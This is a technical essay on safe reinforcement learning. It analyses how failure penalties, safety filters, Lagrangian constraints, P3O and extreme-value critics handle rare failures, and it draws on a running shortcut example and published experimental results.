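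The formula does not depend on how much harm a failure does. If the shortcut failed once in a million attempts, the Minmax penalty would be a million, and the agent would avoid the shortcut even if the harm from a failure were equivalent to losing only 2000 in reward. That suits a designer who wants to avoid failure no matter how much reward the agent gives up, but not one who wants to maximize expected reward.

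An agent cannot easily measure $D$ and $C$, so the training algorithm uses a substitute. It records the lowest and highest values that the rewards or the critic's predictions have reached and subtracts the highest from the lowest. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the environment's reward with this difference. The substitute sets $C$ to 1, which is correct if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach a safe goal. In stochastic environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as failures lower the critic's predictions.

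A rare failure hardly lowers the critic's predictions. Suppose the environment marks a failed shortcut as unsafe but gives it a reward of 0. The critic's predictions stay between 0 and 1, so the estimated penalty is -1, the same as under reward clipping, and the agent takes the shortcut. The estimate omits the factor $1/C$, which would have been 1000. If the environment instead gives the failure a reward of -2000, the estimate becomes -2001 and the problem disappears.

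Failures were much more common in the experiments. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for entering a pool of lava from 0 to 5 in a small grid where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty was a good compromise. When random moves became more frequent, the estimate grew, but the failure rate also rose because the agent started next to the lava.

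A later experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode with a reward of -1. Over ten runs, plain TRPO and two methods that limit expected cost, TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), earned similar returns, with relatively high failure rates and short episodes. TRPO with the estimated penalty failed far less often and still learned the task, though its returns were lower. The main comparison did not include TRPO with a large fixed penalty, so the lower failure rate may come from using a penalty above 1 rather than from estimating it.

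### Larger penalties and the loss of return

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used PPO to train an agent to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight. The agent earned up to 1 per step for staying near the path and incurred a fixed penalty on every step where it broke a limit on position, speed or angle. In the evaluation, a safety filter could replace dangerous commands with the nearest safe ones. The returns in the table exclude the penalties and have a maximum of 250.

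| Penalty per violation | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |

The agents did not converge with penalties above 1. With violations on about three quarters of the steps, a penalty of 1 already cancels most of the reward the agent can get, so larger penalties probably outweighed the reward for following the path. This problem differs from the noise caused by a rare penalty. The standard deviations of the returns are about 10 to 17, so the small differences between rows mean little. In training for a simpler flight on a real drone, a penalty of 1 reduced violations from 48% to 14% of steps.

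Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got better results by running the filter during training, starting each episode from a safe state and penalizing the agent for the size of the filter's corrections. Violations fell to about 0.2% of steps, and training converged at all four penalty weights from 0.1 to 100. When they removed the filter, agents trained with a weak penalty did much worse than the others because they had learned to rely on the filter. The return was 11 at a weight of 0.1 and 31 at 1, but 211 at 10 and 202 at 100.

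A correction is useful as a training signal because it comes before the failure and occurs more often than failures do. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) use the same idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. They estimate how much an action would raise the probability of failure compared with a safe backup policy. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over, and the episode ends for the learning agent with a penalty of size $P$.

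Suppose the agent's return in this modified task is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove that, once the rule is removed,

$$\text{failure probability} \le \text{failure probability with the rule} + \frac{\varepsilon}{P}, \qquad \text{lost return} \le \Big(P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)q + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the discounted probability that the rule would have interrupted the policy used for comparison. A larger $P$ tightens the safety guarantee and weakens the guarantee on return. Their experiments with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, followed this pattern. Larger penalties lowered the final return, raised safety and made the agent learn to be safe sooner.

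If every state where the rule can intervene offers an action that avoids intervention, any penalty $P$ above zero makes the best policy avoid it. Otherwise, an agent may accept a gain now and a guaranteed penalty later. To deter the agent from taking a gain of 1 now, a penalty $T$ steps later must exceed $\gamma^{-T}$, which is about 150 for 500 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the half-cheetah tests, a rule that planned several steps ahead worked with any nonzero penalty, while a one-step rule needed a fairly large one.

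In the shortcut example, an accurate rule with a threshold of 0 would block every attempt. The agent would get a small penalty each time instead of a huge one once in a thousand attempts, and neither reward clipping nor advantage normalization could hide the small penalty. But the rule has to distinguish a risk of 0.001 from zero. At the threshold of 0.08 that Wagener and colleagues used in one test, an added risk of 0.001 would not trigger the rule.

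### A constraint instead of a penalty

Designers can also keep failures out of the reward entirely. The environment then gives two signals, a reward and a cost, and the cost is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes its expected return $J_R$ while keeping its expected total cost $J_C$ below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

If a failure can happen only once per episode, $J_C$ is the probability of failure, apart from discounting. A second critic predicts future costs, which gives each action a cost advantage alongside its reward advantage. A common method subtracts the cost with a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts that weight during training:

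$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the constraint's limit and falls while the agent stays below it. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) uses the same update for a weight on the uncertainty of a learned model, and estimates $J_C$ from a single episode.

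For a fixed $\lambda$, the combined objective is the same as an ordinary reward with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each failure, but the code processes it differently. Reward clipping does not affect the cost, because a cost of 1 is already within the usual range and the multiplier $\lambda$ now represents the failure's severity. If a failed shortcut has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, taking the shortcut gains 0.999 in reward and adds 0.001 in cost on average, so the agent refuses it once $\lambda$ exceeds 999.

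The multiplier $\lambda$ can take a very long time to reach 999. Suppose the agent always takes the shortcut, the limit is 0.0001 and the multiplier's step size $\alpha$ is 0.05, the value used in Wagener and colleagues' constrained baselines. Each update raises $\lambda$ by $0.05 \times 0.0009$, so it takes about 22 million updates. Multiplying the cost and the limit by 1000 reduces this to about 22 updates, because $\lambda$ rises a thousand times as fast and needs to reach only 0.999. Those baselines used a failure probability limit of 0.01, which is ten times the shortcut's risk, so with that limit the multiplier would never rise.

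Even a very large multiplier may not be enough for the average update to make the shortcut less likely, depending on how the code normalizes advantages. The table shows the multiplier needed for the agent that takes the shortcut half the time and learns from minibatches of 64.

| Processing of the two advantages | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| No normalization | 999 |
| Reward advantages normalized, cost advantages only centered | about 2000 |
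| Reward and cost advantages normalized separately | about 250 |
| Advantages combined first, then normalized | none is enough |
| Any of the above, with the gradient clipped to a length of 0.5 | none is enough |

Separate normalization preserves the direction of the cost signal here because the cost has only two values. Combining the advantages before normalizing them restores the square-root bound, so the multiplier can grow indefinitely without changing the agent's choice. Gradient-norm clipping has the same effect because it limits the gradient norm of a minibatch with a failure to 0.5, whatever the value of $\lambda$. An engineer therefore has to check the order of these operations as well as whether the cost has its own critic.

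In larger tasks, separate normalization inflates small critic errors and minor failures, as it does for rewards, and the multiplier then enlarges them again.

The table applies when each sample's observed cost enters its advantage. If the code instead uses the cost critic's prediction for each action, the gradient has no spikes to clip, but training the critic to distinguish 0.001 from zero takes the sample sizes calculated earlier.

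### Finite penalty factors

A multiplier that changes during training can be hard to tune. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that methods of this kind are sensitive to its starting value and learning rate. Their algorithm, P3O, minimizes

$$L_R(\theta) + \kappa\,\max\{0,\ L_C(\theta)\}.$$

$L_R$ is PPO's clipped objective with its sign reversed, and $L_C$ estimates how far the new policy would exceed the cost limit. The second term is zero while the agent satisfies the constraint. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the unclipped objective, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least the optimal multiplier. With a squared penalty, the factor would have to be infinite for the solutions to match.

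For the shortcut example, a factor of about 1000 would therefore be enough. But Zhang and colleagues show that $\kappa$ should not be too large. P3O evaluates a new policy on states visited by the old one, and the upper bound on the resulting error is proportional to $\kappa\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ is the new policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one. If $\kappa$ rises from 1 to 1000, $\delta$ must shrink by a factor of a million to keep the bound from rising. Rescaling the cost does not help, because the bound also depends on the size of the cost advantages.

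In practice, Zhang and colleagues normalized the advantages and used the same fixed $\kappa$ on different tasks. Results were stable over a wide range of $\kappa$ values. They compared P3O with three other constrained methods, CPO, FOCOPS and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. In the other, a point robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The table gives averages over five seeds.

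| Method | Circle: reward | Circle: cost (limit 50) | Apples: reward | Apples: cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO with multiplier | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

P3O earned the most reward on both tasks and stayed at or near the cost limits, while CPO exceeded both limits. The limits allow 50 units of cost per episode in one task and 0.5 in the other, so the agents had plenty of data on costs.

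When failures are rare, P3O's penalty term would often switch off. If the shortcut agent takes the shortcut half the time, about 36% of its 2048-sample batches contain no failure. The measured cost in such a batch is zero, which is below any positive limit, so the update initially follows the reward alone, even if the cost critic predicts danger.

### Failures too rare to observe

A multiplier or a penalty factor responds only to costs that the agent incurs or a critic predicts. The next table shows how common failures were, or how common the designers allowed them to be. The last two rows come from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which tested agents that had been trained without a constraint.

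| Experiment | Event | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor without a filter | Step outside the limits | 67–83% of training steps |
| Four-legged robot on a circle | Unit of cost | Limit of 50 per episode |
| Point robot collecting apples | Unit of cost | Limit of 0.5 per episode |
| Constrained baselines for the half-cheetah | Entering an unsafe state | Limit of 1% |
| Simulated driving | Hitting a wall | Once in about 1000 episodes |
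| Simulated humanoid | Falling | Once in about 110,000 episodes |

The humanoid agents had trained for about 300,000 episodes. An agent as reliable as the typical finished one would fall about three times in that many episodes, far too few for a cost critic to learn which situations are dangerous. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. A constraint method would measure a cost of zero for each and lower its multiplier.

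The paper notes that safe-learning methods typically assume good knowledge of the environment's dynamics or an accurate learned model. It instead trains a failure predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. Using this predictor to choose starting conditions revealed a failure after a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the humanoid, and 5 instead of 1000 for driving. A cost critic trained on stored data from the whole run could also benefit from earlier failures, if later agents fail in similar situations. It would not help with the shortcut, which fails without warning.

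Another approach tries to learn more from the few bad outcomes the agent does encounter. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, use a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns. They point out that direct estimates of its extreme quantiles are very noisy when few samples lie there. A theorem in extreme value theory offers a substitute. For many distributions, the amount $x$ by which a loss exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

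$$H(x) = 1 - \Big(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the heaviness of the tail. Their method, EVAC, fits these two numbers for each state and action, and uses the fitted curve for the worst 4% of returns. The policy then maximizes the average of roughly the worst 5%.

NS and colleagues tested EVAC on five tasks with a risky region, such as running above a certain speed. Each step in that region had a 3% or 5% chance of a large penalty. The table shows the percentage of steps that trained agents spent there.

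| Task | Penalty probability per risky step | EVAC | Three other risk-averse methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 2.9% | 17–41% |
| Hopper | 5% | 3.7% | 11–56% |
| Walker2d | 5% | 3.0% | 15–20% |
| Point robot, one large hazard | 5% | 0% | 11–18% |
| Point robot, several hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 13–22% |

EVAC avoided the risky regions much better than the other methods on every task, but it earned less reward on Hopper and Walker2d. The other methods also optimized for bad outcomes and used the same critic architecture, so the fitted tail is a likely cause of the improvement. NS and colleagues call the penalties "extremely rare", but an agent that spent a quarter of its 100,000 training steps in the risky region would receive about 1250 of them.

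Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes changes the agent's goal as well as the estimate. For the shortcut, that average is about -39, and the agent avoids the shortcut whenever the penalty exceeds 49, rather than 999 as with the ordinary mean. The fitted tail itself would add little here because the theorem requires losses that become gradually rarer as they get larger, and the shortcut has no outcomes between +1 and -2000. EVAC also fits the tail to values drawn from its own critic, so if the critic has never been trained on a failure, the fitted tail won't include one.
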